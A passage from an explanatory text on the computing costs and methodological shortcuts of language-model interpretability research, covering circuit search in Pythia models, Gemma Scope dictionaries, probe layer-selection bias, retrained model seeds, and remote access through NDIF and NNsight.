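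The computation in the fourth row is manageable even for a broad study, and Gidi and colleagues patched every head in turn for 29 languages. Yao and colleagues used gradients to shortlist neurons before testing them because of the amount of computation shown in the last row.

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how much computing it takes to search a model's connections. Makou and colleagues count 10,009 possible connections in Pythia-1b but 80,581 in Pythia-410m, which has more layers and heads. Each run takes less computing in Pythia-410m, yet testing every connection once still takes about three times as much as in Pythia-1b. Pythia-1.4b has as many connections as Pythia-410m, and testing them takes about 12 times as much computing as in Pythia-1b.

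Searching for all 75 circuits in five Pythia models took Makou and colleagues about 736 GPU-hours, or a month on one GPU. They had considered gradient methods that rank all the connections at once, but in models above 160 million parameters, circuits found this way recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy at copying. Circuits of the same size from the slower search recovered 79 to 99 per cent. Makou and colleagues point out that ranking connections separately can select ones that don't join up. The result may be specific to their task, because one of these gradient methods has the best average score on a public benchmark for finding circuits.

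### Dictionaries for every layer

Sparse autoencoders require much more compute. A dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Pythia-1b has about 67 million weights, so a set for all 16 layers has slightly more weights than the model itself.

Until 2024, researchers mostly trained dictionaries on tiny models or on single layers of larger ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) then covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with more than 400 dictionaries. Training them took about 15 per cent as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, about 340,000 times the 66 GB in the Pythia-1b example.

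Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the original Gemma Scope, and training more than a trillion parameters. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes training dictionaries on batches of 4,096 vectors, with a sparsity penalty that rises over the first 50,000 steps. A dictionary has therefore processed about 205 million vectors before the penalty reaches full strength. On the same schedule, training dictionaries for every layer of Pythia-1b to that point would take about three times as much arithmetic as patching every neuron on 400 five-token sentences. But any number of later studies can use a finished dictionary, whereas a round of patching covers one behaviour.

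Google DeepMind trained dictionaries for every layer, but it used the widest range of settings at only four depths, 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each model. The table shows this coverage for the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, whose 26 layers are numbered from 0. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on several layers at once.

| | Every layer | Layers 7, 13, 17 and 22 |
|---|---|---|
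| Number of features | 16k or 256k | 16k, 64k, 256k or 1 million |
| Target for active features | 10 or 100 | 10, 50 or 150 |
| Repeats with other random seeds | none | for one setting |
| Crosscoder | none | one set for the four layers together |

At these four layers, researchers can check whether a feature survives a change of random seed without training a new dictionary, which they would have to do at any other layer. The team also recommends the four layers to people looking for features tied to a particular behaviour. Later findings will therefore tend to come from these layers, whether or not the most interesting computation happens there. For example, Zhou's steering of Qwen2.5 1.5B worked only in a narrow band of layers, and a similar band in Gemma would fall between the third and fourth of these layers.

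The simplest circuit diagrams are available only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, because they are built from cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the MLP outputs of all layers together, and each of its features can contribute to its own layer and every later one. The number of weights grows with the number of pairs of layers connected in this way, which is 351 in Gemma 3 1B and 1,953 in the 62-layer 27B model. McDougall and colleagues trained these transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models, and found that the resulting diagrams need fewer features than those built from single-layer transcoders.

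### What the shortcuts do to the results

Agarwal and colleagues trained their structural and head-word probes on every layer, but trained the orthogonal probe on only one layer per model, the one where the structural probe did best. They cite limited computing resources and the close relationship between the two probes as reasons. In a model of width 4,096, the orthogonal probe has 16 times as many weights as the structural probe, so training it on one layer saved considerable computation. But it may have done better on another layer, in which case its reported scores are too low. Using the same layer also makes the two probes' scores more alike, which is another reason not to treat their matching results on anaphor agreement as independent.

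Yao and colleagues tested sets of neurons only at sizes that were powers of two, because finding the exact number needed for agreement would have been "prohibitively expensive". Going from one neuron to all 131,072 this way takes only 18 tests. If adding neurons could only strengthen the effect, a few more tests would be enough to find the exact number. Without that guarantee, a researcher has to try every size in turn.

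The estimates are good enough to show that the circuit in Pythia-1b shrinks during training, because the fall is too large to be explained by an error within a single doubling. The rise from 21 neurons at step 18,000 to 31 at the end of training is less certain, because both numbers lie between the tested sizes of 16 and 32.

Some papers simplify their methods without mentioning computing cost. In one experiment, Li and Subramani averaged the outputs of all the attention heads in a layer before probing them. In the middle layers, probes on these averages identified words with roughly 20 to 40 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 to 90 per cent for probes on the residual stream. Averaging can cancel out information that a single head carries, so the low scores don't show that the heads lack it. Testing each head separately would show whether they do, but would require probing 336 heads in Qwen2.5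 1.5B.

Reporting only the best layer's score makes models with more layers look better than they are. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 80 per cent at every layer, and a test on 1,600 words gives each score a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the best of 16 layers will score about 81.8 per cent on average, and the best of 80 layers about 82.4. In practice the bias is smaller, because neighbouring layers tend to fail on the same words. Researchers can remove it by choosing the layer on separate data, as Agarwal and colleagues effectively did when they chose layers on newspaper text and measured tree recovery on BLiMP.

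Choosing a layer in advance, as Ravulapalli and Chadha do in their work on binding, avoids that bias but can miss the information altogether. Saving activations from every second or third layer would often be better than saving only one layer, since it still takes less storage than saving them all and shows whether the score rises or falls from layer to layer.

The need to limit computation also favours simple tasks. Yao and colleagues used only nouns and verbs that are single tokens, so they could measure agreement by comparing two probabilities at one position. The copying task that Makou and colleagues chose also has a one-token answer, and their four larger models get it right at least 92.9 per cent of the time. These choices are sensible, because a circuit for a task the model fails would be hard to interpret. But as a result, researchers know most about behaviours that small models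 have mastered and that a single word can reveal. They know less about behaviours that meet neither condition, such as keeping track of who did what over several sentences.

Makou and colleagues also followed the standard practice of keeping or removing each connection at all positions together. Their prompts have 21 tokens, so treating the positions separately would give about 21 times as many connections to test. A circuit found the usual way can't show that a connection matters only at the subject.

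### Seeds, checkpoints and repeats

Despite these limits, small models are practical to train several times. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training ten versions of Pythia-410m takes about 6 per cent as much compute as training one 70-billion-parameter model on the same text. Researchers can then check whether a result holds when training starts from different random weights, which is impossible with only one copy of a model.

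In the agreement circuit, the leading head moved to an earlier layer in Pythia-1b. This might have looked like a general rule if the study had not also included ten versions of Pythia-410m, most of which did not show the move. Nine of those versions come from PolyPythias, a published set of retrained models that stops at 410 million parameters. The study therefore had only one Pythia-1b to examine and could not test whether the move recurs across retrained models of that size.

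Repeating a search on the same model is just as informative, as the unstable connections in Makou and colleagues' circuits showed. Makou and colleagues say the amount of computing required limited how many repeats and search settings they could try. Moving the threshold for removing a connection one step up or down changed circuit sizes by a factor of about two to three, but barely affected how well the circuits worked on other kinds of input. A claim about how many connections a behaviour needs is therefore much less reliable than a claim that two circuits do the same job.

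A pattern found in ten small models is worth looking for in a model 70 times larger, though it may not hold there.

### Shared access to large models

Researchers who don't own the hardware to run large models can now do some of these experiments remotely. The main service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), developed by Northeastern University with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Users write ordinary Python code with a package called NNsight, which turns the experiment into a list of operations to insert into the model's computation and sends the list to a server where the model is already loaded. Several users can run experiments on the same copy of the model, and the server returns only the values each user has marked for saving.

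This removes the cost of hosting a model and much of the storage problem. A researcher can measure a patch's effect while the data is still on the server, then download one number per sentence instead of 1.3 TB of activations. NNsight also lets researchers compute gradients, change weights and train additional small models. The same code runs locally, so a researcher can develop an experiment on a small model before running it remotely on a large one.

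According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, users can read and change the internals of models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, and can request other models, including checkpoints. NDIF's *Get Started* also lists DeepSeek-R1 models and offers free registration. The publicly funded hardware is for research and teaching by people with a US affiliation or collaborator, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains, but the software is available worldwide. People who don't write code can use a browser version.

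A European counterpart is at an earlier stage. *eDIF* (2025) reports on a pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, in which 16 researchers ran activation patching and similar experiments on models from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Competitions can also provide computing time. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a planned contest on models that solve mathematics problems, in which teams can apply for up to 10,000 GPU-hours on H200 cards, more than 13 times what Makou and colleagues used.

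Repeated runs of a large model take a lot of computation, even for researchers who have access to a loaded copy. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each. Patching every head and MLP layer once takes about 113 times as many runs as in Pythia-1b, and each run takes about 400 times as much arithmetic, so the whole experiment takes roughly 45,000 times as much. Probes and gradient attribution need only a few runs, so they are far easier to use at this scale than a search through single components.

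Open weights are often not enough to answer questions about the effect of training data. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists the data itself, checkpoints and gradients as further needs. A service can load a checkpoint only if the developer has saved and published it. For a study like the one that followed the agreement circuit through training, the choice of model therefore still depends mainly on what developers release.
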